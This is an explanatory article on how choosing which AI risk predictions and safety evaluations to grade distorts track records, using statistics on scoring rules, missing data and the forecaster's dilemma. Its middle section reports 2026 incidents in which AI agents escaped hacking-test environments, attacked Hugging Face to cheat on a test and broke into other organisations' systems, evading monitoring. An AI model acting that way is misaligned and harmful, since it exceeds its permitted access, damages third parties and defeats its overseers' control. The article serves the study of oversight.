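# Selective scoring of AI risk predictions and safety evaluations

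## What is being scored, and how does choosing what to score distort the result?

Selective scoring means grading only some of the claims a person or organisation has made, where the choice of claims is related to how they turned out. It can make a track record look better or worse than it is, even if every grade is correct. Survey researchers and medical statisticians have long known the problem, because people who answer a questionnaire or return for a follow-up visit often differ from those who do not. It also affects public statements about AI risk. Forecasters publish probabilities of AI-related disasters, developers publish safety test results, and companies announce that a new model is safe enough to release. Later, somebody compares a fraction of these statements with events.

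A *risk claim* is any statement about AI danger or safety that later events could support or contradict. Forecasts are the clearest examples. Suppose a forecaster writes in January 2026 that an AI-run cyberattack has a 20% chance of shutting down a hospital before the end of 2027. The event, deadline and probability are explicit, so in January 2028 anyone can check whether it happened.

A safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, usually before release. Its result describes what the model did on particular tasks on a particular day, such as failing to break into a practice network, but people use it to predict what will happen after release. If the evaluators conclude that the model cannot carry out a network attack without expert help, readers will expect that no novice will manage one with it in the coming months. That expectation can turn out wrong. *The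 Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper on testing AI models throughout their period of use, explains that testing before release is occasional, while a model in use is continually exposed to new users, surroundings and methods of attack. The paper cites the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that attackers had planted malicious prompts in generative AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025.

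A release judgement is the decision that a model is safe enough to put into use. It tends to come with a claim such as "with these safeguards, the remaining risk of serious misuse is low", which amounts to a prediction that serious misuse will be rare or absent. To grade that prediction, somebody has to settle what counts as serious and over what period. One workable version would be that no confirmed case of the model contributing to a death comes to light in its first year.

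A claim's *resolution* is the decision, under a stated rule, about whether it came true. The *hit rate* is the share of scored claims that came true. A claim of safety comes true if the harm does not occur. The hit rate does not account for confidence, so a forecaster who gave a claim 55% and one who gave it 99% get the same credit if it comes true.

Glenn Brier proposed a score in 1950 that does take account of it. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 90% to an event that happened gets (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01; if the event did not happen, the score is 0.81. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all of these numbers.)

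The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. The property holds only if the question is scored whatever the outcome, and it doesn't account for how the questions were selected. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, point out that such rules use only the reported forecasts and ignore which questions a person chose to answer. That choice is informative because good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones.

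### Where selection enters

Selection begins before scoring, because people write down far fewer expectations than they hold and developers choose which dangers to test for. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that developers, who have a commercial interest in releasing their models, design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. This argument rests on incentives, but if it is right, many of the claims most likely to fail are never recorded.

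Vague wording also lets an author count a claim as a hit if things go well and call it too loose to grade if they go badly. "Advanced models may pose significant risks in the near future" can hardly turn out false, and "our safeguards substantially reduce the risk" can be defended after almost any incident.

Then someone decides which claims to revisit and when. The date affects the score because a forecast that some harm will occur by 2030 can be confirmed at any time before the deadline but can't be proven wrong until then. Anyone who grades a batch of these forecasts in 2027 and counts only those with a definite answer will find a hit rate of 100%. The bias is reversed for claims that a harm will *not* occur by 2030, because only the wrong ones can be settled early.

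It also matters who does the grading. Suppose a developer said that its model gives attackers "no meaningful help", and a criminal then uses the model to polish phishing e-mails. The developer and its critics will probably disagree about what "meaningful" covers, and so about whether the claim failed. An outside evaluator helps, but may not control what is published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that developers and evaluators may disagree about which findings belong in a public summary, and that this can delay publication or cut relevant context. Its example of a better arrangement is the Frontier Risk Report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval.

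The next step is choosing which scores to publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides large-scale data on this, though for test results and not the later grading of claims. It collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Relying on a single source is therefore risky, and readers are unlikely to notice if that source withheld a less flattering result. Safety benchmarks rely less than most on developers alone. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on them, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps.

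Company policy leaves room for developers to choose which safety results to publish. Amazon promises to publish "information about" its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that this is not a promise to publish all of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that reporting on outside audits varies between developers and even within the same developer. System cards, the documents that developers issue with new models, often mention outside evaluators only in general terms. Researchers use the term *file drawer* for results that nobody published or went back to.

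The last choice is how to average the scores. If ten claims that nobody doubted come true and one important claim fails, the hit rate is 91%. An average can give equal weight to every claim, every topic or every forecaster, and someone who has already seen the outcomes can pick whichever version looks best.

The direction of the distortion at each of these steps depends on who is choosing. People who made claims have reason to revisit the ones that held, while their critics have reason to revisit the ones that failed. Reviews triggered only by disasters also favour failures. This can happen without dishonesty. A safety team writes a retrospective about the safeguard that worked because its success gives them something to write about, and a journalist looks up old assurances about a product because the product has just failed.

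Selection can arise even when nobody wants a particular result. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, studied software that predicts hospital laboratory results and advises doctors not to order a test if the result is already clear. Doctors who follow the advice skip the tests whose results the software predicted most confidently, so it is scored mostly on hard cases. In simulations, this lowered its apparent ability to tell normal from abnormal results by up to 20%, which Corbin and colleagues thought might be enough to make a hospital scrap a tool that worked.

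### How large the distortion is

Algebra gives the exact size of the bias. Suppose someone made N claims. For each claim, let R be 1 if somebody scored it and 0 if nobody did, and let S be the score it received or would have received. S can be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, or a Brier score. Let E denote the average over all N claims, scored or not.

The mean score of the scored claims is then E[RS]/E[R]: the total score of the claims with R = 1, divided by how many there are. Subtract the mean of all claims, E[S], and put everything over one denominator:

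E[RS]/E[R] − E[S] = (E[RS] − E[R] × E[S]) / E[R] = Cov(R,S) / E[R]

The last step only applies the definition of covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, builds a theory of large, biased samples on this formula, which he calls a trivial variation of an identity from the 1950s. The formula holds without any assumption about motives or chance. The bias is zero if R and S are uncorrelated, however few claims anyone scored. Otherwise, a given covariance produces a larger bias when the scored share, E[R], is smaller.

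To illustrate the formula, suppose a developer has made 200 risk claims, of which 140 held and 60 failed, so its true hit rate is 70%. It revisits 60% of the claims that held and 20% of those that failed.

| | Held | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 84 | 12 | 96 |
| Not scored | 56 | 48 | 104 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The developer can truthfully report that 84 of its 96 scored claims held, a hit rate of 87.5%. In the formula, E[R] is 96/200 = 0.48, E[S] is 0.70 and E[RS] is 84/200 = 0.42. The covariance is 0.42 − 0.48 × 0.70 = 0.084. Dividing by 0.48 gives 0.175, the 17.5-percentage-point gap between 87.5% and 70%.

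When claims are scored only as hits or misses, odds give this result more quickly. The true odds are 140 to 60, or 7 to 3. A claim that held was three times as likely to get a score as one that failed, so the apparent odds are three times as high, at 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Only the ratio of the two revisiting rates matters, so rates of 6% and 2% would on average produce the same percentage. A developer whose claims held only half the time would also average 87.5% if it were seven times as likely to revisit a hit as a miss.

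Suppose a critic with the opposite habit revisits 20% of the hits and 60% of the misses among the same 200 claims. The critic's list has 28 hits and 36 misses, a hit rate of 43.75%. The covariance is the same size as before with the sign reversed, −0.084, but the critic scored only 64 claims, so the gap from the full set's 70% is larger, at 26.25 points. Every entry in both lists is accurate. Pooling the lists gives 112 hits out of 160, exactly 70%, only because the two habits mirror each other. The pooled figure changes with how many claims each side revisits. If the critic revisited half as many, 10% of the hits and 30% of the misses, it would be 76.6%.

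A proper scoring rule does not protect against any of this. Suppose the developer had honestly assigned 70% to each of the 200 claims. Its mean Brier score would be 0.21 over all of them but 0.14 over the 96 that were scored. A forecaster who knows that most failures will go unexamined also does best by overstating its confidence. If the developer had put 87.5% on every claim, its score would have worsened to 0.24 on the full list but improved to 0.11 on the 96.

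### Claims that go missing at random

How far a reader can correct for selective scoring depends on why some claims go unscored. Statisticians distinguish three cases, using terms that go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Scores are *missing completely at random* if the chance that a claim goes unscored is unrelated to the claim, as when a coin toss decides. They are *missing at random* if that chance depends on things the reader can see, such as the claim's topic, but not on the unseen outcome once those things are accounted for. They are *missing not at random* if the chance still depends on the outcome after that adjustment.

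The term "missing at random" has caused some confusion. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found that Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors meant a stronger condition that covers every pattern that could have occurred. For a track record, Rubin's condition applies to the particular list of scored claims, and the stronger one applies to how the developer chooses claims in general.

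The term "missing at random" is also misleading, because scores missing in this way can still bias the hit rate. Suppose the developer's 200 claims consist of 100 routine ones, of which 90 held, and 100 novel ones, of which 50 held. The developer scores 80 routine claims and 20 novel ones, chosen at random within each group. On average, 72 of the routine claims and 10 of the novel ones will be hits, giving a hit rate of 82%. That is 12 points above the true rate of 70%, even though outcomes played no part in the choice. A reader who knows which claims were routine can correct this by calculating the two rates separately, 90% and 50%, and weighting them equally. The main example can't be corrected this way, because the developer chose claims by outcome and left no visible label that could stand in for it.

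Corbin and colleagues simulated both situations with 10,000 cases and a model that was right 75% of the time. When selection depended on information visible in the data, the model's apparent accuracy rose to 85% if easy cases were more likely to be scored and fell to 63% if hard cases were. Its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, still looked correct. When selection depended on the outcome, meaning whether the event happened, accuracy stayed at 75% because of a symmetry in the set-up, but a perfectly calibrated model appeared to overstate or understate the risk. A claimant who instead selects cases by whether the claim was right distorts the hit rate directly.

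Readers cannot tell from the scored claims alone which situation applies. Rubin's condition is untestable, as *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) notes, because testing it would require the missing outcomes. Analysts often assume it anyway. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) thinks the assumption is rarely credible for observational data. He suggests that scientists agree on it only for an ideal randomised experiment, in which everyone complies and nobody drops out. A company choosing which of its old safety claims to write about is in a very different situation.

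### What a reader can conclude from 96 scored claims

Manski instead assumes nothing about the missing outcomes and works out what can still be concluded from the data. Suppose a reader knows that the developer made 200 claims but sees scores for only 96, of which 84 held. If all 104 unscored claims failed, the true hit rate is 84/200 = 42%. If they all held, it is 188/200 = 94%. The true rate must lie between these bounds, and the 52-point gap between them equals the percentage of claims that nobody scored.

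Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply the same reasoning to election polls. They recommend that a pollster who must give one number use the midpoint of the interval, because this minimizes the largest possible error. Here the midpoint is 68%, which cannot be wrong by more than 26 points, whereas the advertised 87.5% could be wrong by 45.5. The midpoint is this close to the true 70% only by luck. They also show that such bounds can be much wider than a published margin of error. For a New York Times/Siena poll in 2024, interviewers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532. The published margin of sampling error was 2.8 points. Without any assumptions about the people who did not answer, Dominitz and Manski's formula gives a total margin of about 49 points.

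Critics often complain that intervals this wide are useless. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped to propose a similar worst-case calculation in 1954, later said much the same about its results. Manski answers that the width reflects what the data can support, and that anyone who wants a narrower interval should say which assumption narrows it. He calls the trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. Some assumptions reduce credibility only a little. If the reader assumes that the developer was no keener to revisit its failures than its successes, the unscored claims cannot have done better than the scored ones, and the upper limit drops from 94% to the advertised figure of 87.5%.

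A critic's list can help too. The developer's list shows that at least 84 of the 200 claims held, and the critic's shows that at least 36 failed. A reader who has both knows that the hit rate is between 42% and 82%, and has to trust only each side's grading, not its choice of claims.

All of these limits depend on knowing that the developer made 200 claims in total. Most readers of a track record see only the scored claims and don't know how many others there were. If the developer might have made a thousand claims, or ten thousand, then 84 hits and 12 misses are compatible with almost any hit rate. A *claim register*, a complete and dated list of all claims, scored or not, gives readers the total, which is useful even before any more claims are scored.

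### Why scoring more claims need not help

One might hope that a larger record would solve the problem. Meng shows when it will not, by rewriting the covariance formula as a product of three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between R and S, which he calls the data defect correlation; f is the share of claims that someone scored; and σ is the standard deviation of the scores over the full list. For the developer, ρ is about 0.37, the square root is 1.04 and σ is 0.46, so the product is again 0.175.

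Suppose the developer makes ten times as many claims and treats them in the same way. It now has 2,000 claims and 960 scores. All three factors are unchanged, so the hit rate is still 87.5%, but the usual 95% margin of error shrinks from 6.6 points to 2.1. A reader who mistakes the scored claims for a random sample will become more certain of the wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

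Scoring more of the original 200 claims may not reduce the error either. If the developer revisits 90% of its hits and 30% of its misses, it scores 144 claims instead of 96, with 126 hits and 18 misses, and the hit rate is still 87.5%. The larger share f would have reduced the error by itself, but the correlation ρ rises by just enough to cancel the gain. The error shrinks only when the developer starts to run out of hits, because any further claims it scores must then be misses.

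Meng measures the loss as the size of the random sample that would have the same average squared error. For the developer's 96 claims, that size is about seven. A random sample of 20 claims would typically miss the true rate by about 10 points, compared with 17.5 points for the 96 the developer chose.

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from surveys that could later be checked against official figures. Meng estimated that in the 2016 US presidential election the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to pollsters was about −0.005. That was enough to make an estimate based on 2.3 million people's answers, about 1% of eligible voters, no more accurate than one from a random sample of 400. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared survey results with an official count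 of COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, could be no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of vaccination in India with the government's records. The survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by 37 points on average, and the one with 2,700 by 14.

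These examples do not apply to AI track records without adjustment. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that even a small data defect correlation can severely cut the effective sample size when the population is large, as it is in national surveys. Lists of risk claims run to hundreds or thousands, so a correlation of 0.005 would hardly matter. But the correlation may be far higher for these lists, because someone reviewing their own old predictions already knows which ones held, whereas people who skip a survey do not do so to shift its result.

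Higher coverage does help. Meng compares a self-reported dataset covering 80% of American voters with a random survey of 1%, of whom 60% respond. The larger dataset is more accurate unless its correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. Similarly, if the developer had scored 190 of its 200 claims, the worst-case interval would be only 5 points wide, regardless of why it left out the other ten.

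*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply that defends the Facebook survey, argues that Meng's data defect correlation leaves out every source of error except biased sampling, and that the survey needed its size because its purpose was to detect trends. The first point matters for risk claims because Meng's formula, as he says himself, treats each recorded score as correct. If the developer grades leniently and turns four of its 12 misses into hits, its hit rate rises to 88/96, or 91.7%. Selection accounts for 17.5 points of the total error and lenient grading for the other 4.2.

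Nobody can estimate ρ from the scored claims alone, because every claim in that set has R = 1 and the set includes no unscored claims for comparison. Meng could calculate ρ for Trump's voters only because the election revealed the true total. Doing the same for the developer's 96 claims would require the outcomes of the other 104. Statistical corrections that don't use those outcomes must instead rely on assumptions about how the developer chose the 96.

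## What happens when only incidents and surprises prompt a review?

In the example above, the developer and its critic each chose which claims on a list to grade. Usually, people look back only after something goes wrong, to see who had predicted it and who had ruled it out. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives two examples. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press credited the economists who had foreseen it with superior judgement. After an earthquake killed 309 people around the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, prosecutors put a group of scientists on trial for failing to warn the public, and a court sentenced six of them and a government official to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

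The *forecaster's dilemma* arises when people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe. Forecasters then do best by always predicting catastrophe, and a skilful forecaster who doesn't will look incompetent.

### How scoring only disasters rewards alarm

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 1% every year and a second says 50%. Over many years, the first forecaster's mean Brier score is 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099, and the second's is 0.25. If people score only the years in which the event happens, the first gets 0.98 and the second still gets 0.25. A forecaster who says 100% every year gets a perfect 0 in those years, but 0.99 over all years.

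Reviewers don't have to ignore the quiet years completely to create this incentive. Suppose they check a share *a* of the years with an event and a share *b* of the years without one. A forecaster who believes the chance is q, and wants the best score, will choose the p that minimises

a × q(1 − p)² + b × (1 − q)p²

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q, and reviewers check the forecast with probability a if the event happens and b if it doesn't. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by stating p = aq / (aq + b(1 − q)). If q is 1% and reviewers check every event but only one quiet year in a hundred, that forecast is 50.3%. A forecaster who says 50% may therefore hold the same belief as one who says 1%, but better understand which forecasts get reviewed.

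Lerch and colleagues ran a simulation with quantities in place of yes/no events. They generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The outcomes had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with one-third of the variance coming from the predictable part. They compared three forecasters by mean squared error, where lower is better:

| Forecaster | Forecast | All outcomes | Top 5% of outcomes |
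|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | The predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | The predictable part plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all outcomes but the best on the top 5%. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.1, but only 0.7 of that is predictable and the rest is noise. The perfect forecast is therefore about 1.4 too low on average for these outcomes, while the extremist's is only about 1.1 too high.

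The result depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases. New kinds of AI incident are probably hard to predict, since there are few past cases to learn from.

The same reasoning applies to people who become famous for one correct call. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), argue from a formal model that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They found support for this in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's surveys of economic forecasters. Suppose 90 careful forecasters each predict one crisis in ten, and ten others predict a crisis every year. When a crisis arrives, about nine of the careful forecasters and all ten of the others will have predicted it, so more than half of the people who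 were right have no special insight. A reviewer would have to check the forecasts for years without a crisis to tell the two groups apart.

### Safer ways to concentrate on extreme events

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends sorting forecasts by what the forecaster predicted, rather than by what happened, before comparing the two.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 events and a 50% chance to each of 100 others, and that these probabilities are exactly right. On average, ten events from the larger group and 50 from the smaller one will happen. Grouping the events by forecast gives frequencies of 1% and 50%, which match the forecasts, but grouping them by outcome makes the same forecasts look wrong. The 60 events that happened had an average forecast of 42%, so the forecaster seems to have underrated the danger. The 1,040 that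 did not happen had an average forecast of 3.4%, so the forecaster seems to have exaggerated it.

Calibration does not determine the average forecast for events that happened, because that average also depends on the mix of likely and unlikely events. Tichy points out that a supermarket will have over-forecast every item that sold no units on a given day, because nobody predicts negative sales.

Sorting predictions by forecast works only if somebody scores the whole group or a random sample of it. If reviewers look only at incidents, every event they see in the 1% group will have happened. But a reviewer with limited time can safely choose claims by what the claims stated, for example by grading every claim from a given year that called a risk "low".

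A reviewer may still want extreme events to count for more. Threshold-weighted scoring rules make this possible when the forecast is about a quantity, such as the yearly losses from AI-run cyberattacks, and the forecaster gives probabilities for the whole range of possible losses. Each level of loss z then supplies a yes/no question: will losses be at most z? The *continuous ranked probability score* adds up the Brier scores for all these questions. The threshold-weighted version, which Lerch and colleagues take from earlier work by Gneiting and Ranjan, gives each question a weight w(z) before adding:

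twCRPS = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the stated probability that losses will be at most z, y is the actual loss, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 when y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. A reviewer who cares only about losses above $1 billion can set the weight to 1 above that level and 0 below it. Because the weight depends on the question and not on the outcome, every year gets a score. Someone who gave a 50% chance to losses above $2 billion receives a penalty of 0.25 at that threshold even in a year without losses.

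Lerch and colleagues tested this rule on their three forecasters, who this time gave full probability distributions. With all the weight on the range where the top 5% of outcomes fall, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, which restored the correct ranking. However, the weighting did not generally make it easier to tell which of two forecasts was better, and ordinary proper scores often did this with less data. The method is also of little use for a single yes/no claim, because there is only one question to weight. A reviewer can still give some claims more weight than others, as long as they fix the weights before the outcomes are known.

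### What a quiet period shows

Scoring only the years when nothing happens favours reassuring forecasts. If an event has a 10% chance each year, a forecaster who says 0% will beat one who says 10% in about nine years out of ten, and anyone who scored only those years would rate 0% as the perfect forecast.

The effect on forecasters depends on whether their audience remembers failed alarms. Tichy expects people to overlook a prediction of financial crisis as long as the economy does well, so a doomsayer faces no penalty for being wrong. If people do remember failed alarms and mock them, forecasters have a reason to keep quiet about unlikely dangers.

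One quiet year is weak evidence about the level of risk. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a serious incident at 1% and another puts it at 10%. A year without an incident had a 99% chance according to the first estimate and a 90% chance according to the second, so it favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would now give the lower one a 52% chance. It would take 32 quiet years in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1. A year with an incident favours the higher estimate by 10 to 1, about as much as 24 quiet years favour the lower one. People are therefore right to pay more attention to an incident than to a single quiet year, but they still have to count the quiet years.

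Incidents can prompt a review only if somebody notices them and, in the case of the worst catastrophes, if anybody survives to review them. In January, April and May 2026, AI models taking hacking tests broke into real organisations' systems, but according to the published accounts, the developers learned of it only in late July or August.

### The test incidents of 2026

The reviews began after Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its systems, which it announced on 16 July. Three days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own network, and on 20 July it connected that activity to the intrusion. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test.

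OpenAI then reviewed millions of records of model behaviour from past training and evaluation runs, according to its technical report, and found a series of earlier warning signs. On 12 May an agent (a model working on its own with software tools) had left a message for other agents on a server meant only to supply software packages. By 26 May agents were using the server to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to a hacking test, but the responders on call advised that the test could continue. Heavy traffic from the agents brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the faults it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, a day before the agents found another way out.

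OpenAI already had several reasons to doubt that its test environment was sealed when the attack on Hugging Face prompted a thorough review. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some of the signs "should have triggered an earlier response". It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is weak evidence about future attacks of a different kind, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this sort of behaviour.

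The outside investigation was much narrower. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes in detail about 1,200 agents that shared a message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a shorter post of the same name that OpenAI had defined this period. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. Readers have only OpenAI's account of the warning signs in May.

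OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found six in which they had broken into the systems of three organisations. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for several AI developers, had left internet access open by mistake. Neither company had known, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

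Routine checks had little chance of finding the six runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

Anthropic's larger search, in July, also missed a case. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding known cases is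 a useful check on the method, but it does not establish how many unknown ones the search would miss. The first pass also looked specifically for signs of internet access, so it could not test safety claims about unrelated dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

Anthropic did revisit several of its earlier judgements, one of them only weeks old. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have relied on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that looked partly real and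 had no solution within the permitted targets.

Another of the July judgements rested on a single outcome. Anthropic had been cautiously encouraged that its newest model stopped attacking once it recognised that the target was real. When researchers later re-ran the model from various points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the original result may have been luck.

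Meta and Google confirmed their incidents after journalists had reported them. In early August, Meta acknowledged a break-in by one of its models and promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google's case took longer to become public. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) dates the break-ins to May and quotes Irregular as saying that it had notified all the affected developers in late July. The Wall Street Journal made the break-ins public on 18 September. In the statements these outlets carried, both companies addressed the known incidents, and neither mentioned searching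 its other past tests.

A developer's measured hit rate depends on how widely it searches when it reviews its claims. Suppose that ten of the 60 failed claims in the 200-claim example lead to incidents that somebody notices. If the developer reviews only those ten claims, its hit rate is 0%. If it instead reviews all 40 claims it made about the same kind of test, of which 24 held, its hit rate is 60%. That figure is correct for those 40 claims but below the 70% for the full list, because the incidents involved a kind of test about which the developer's claims failed unusually often.

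Anthropic's July search provided such a denominator, with six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how often the claim that the tests were sealed off from the internet was false, because it excludes any run in which a model had internet access by mistake but did no damage.

Reviewing forecasts only after a surprise selects even more directly for bad scores, because people are surprised when an outcome is far from what they expected, which is also when their Brier score is worst. One of the outside investigators wrote a post for Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Such posts help show which assumptions failed, but they are a poor guide to how accurate someone's expectations usually are. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 10% probability to each of 100 events will see about ten of them happen. The mean Brier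 score is 0.81 for those ten surprises and 0.09 for all 100 forecasts.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants developers to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Tracking would reduce the number of failures that go unnoticed, and studying the worst cases is a sensible way to look for causes. But to estimate how often safety claims fail, METR would need to know how many runs or claims the 44 incidents came from. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) argued in a letter about Meta's incident that the United States should set federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure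 before a more consequential incident occurs. Those disclosure rules would still leave out the safety claims that held if they applied only after an incident, whereas scheduled risk reports are due whether or not anything has gone wrong.

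## What do AI forecasters' records look like when every prediction is counted?

A reviewer can grade everything a forecaster predicted for a given date instead of waiting for a surprise. Volunteers did this for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted technology and daily life in 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions for 2009 as correct, and 127 of 147 on a different list.

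Armstrong had not found a satisfactory outside rating, so he organised one in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He first picked ten predictions at random and judged five true to some extent and four false to some extent. He could not classify the other one. Ten is a small sample, but if 94% of the full list had been true by Armstrong's standards, a random ten would include five or fewer true predictions only about once in 10,000 draws.

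Nine volunteers then graded a list of 172 predictions on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group did the same through Youtopia, a volunteering website. In the table, "correct" includes "weakly true".

| Who graded | Predictions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, shorter list | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, longer list | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong, random sample | 10 | 50% |
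| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% |

Selection can explain only part of the gap between Kurzweil's scores and the volunteers'. On his longer list, Kurzweil scored 86%, while the nine volunteers' score was 42%. Suppose he had divided the book into the same 172 predictions and left 25 of them off that list. Even if all 25 had failed, his 127 hits would be 74% of the total, so selection would account for less than a third of the gap. The same calculation for his shorter list gives 59%, so selection could account for up to two-thirds of the gap for that list. The rest must come from how people graded the predictions or divided up the text.

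Grading clearly affected the results, because the two groups of volunteers worked from the same list and still differed by 12 points. Much of the predictions' wording could be read in more than one way. One reader who commented on Armstrong's results noted that "X is Y" can mean that X is always, usually, sometimes or at least once Y. Kurzweil had reason to choose the generous reading. The same reader suggested that volunteers might not know how far some technologies had spread, while Kurzweil might overestimate it. Slightly more than 10% of the volunteers' grades were "cannot decide".

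How people split the text into predictions also affects the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Someone who treated the passage as a single prediction would probably have marked it false.

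Another commenter suspected that Kurzweil might count each claim in a linked block separately if the block came true, but count the whole block as one error if it didn't. The commenter was guessing about his method, but the effect could be large. Suppose a forecaster makes ten blocks of four linked claims, and six blocks come true while four fail. Counted this way, the forecaster has 24 hits and 4 misses, a hit rate of 86%. Counting consistently, either by block or by claim, gives 60%. The uneven counting has the same effect as being four times as likely to include a correct claim in the score as a wrong one.

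Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing his own accuracy. He thought even a 30% success rate was far better than chance, because the predictions were quite specific. Several readers asked what the chance rate was, and nobody had a good answer. One reader remembered reading the book in high school and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. Those notes would be a better baseline than chance, since they would show what another person believed at the time.

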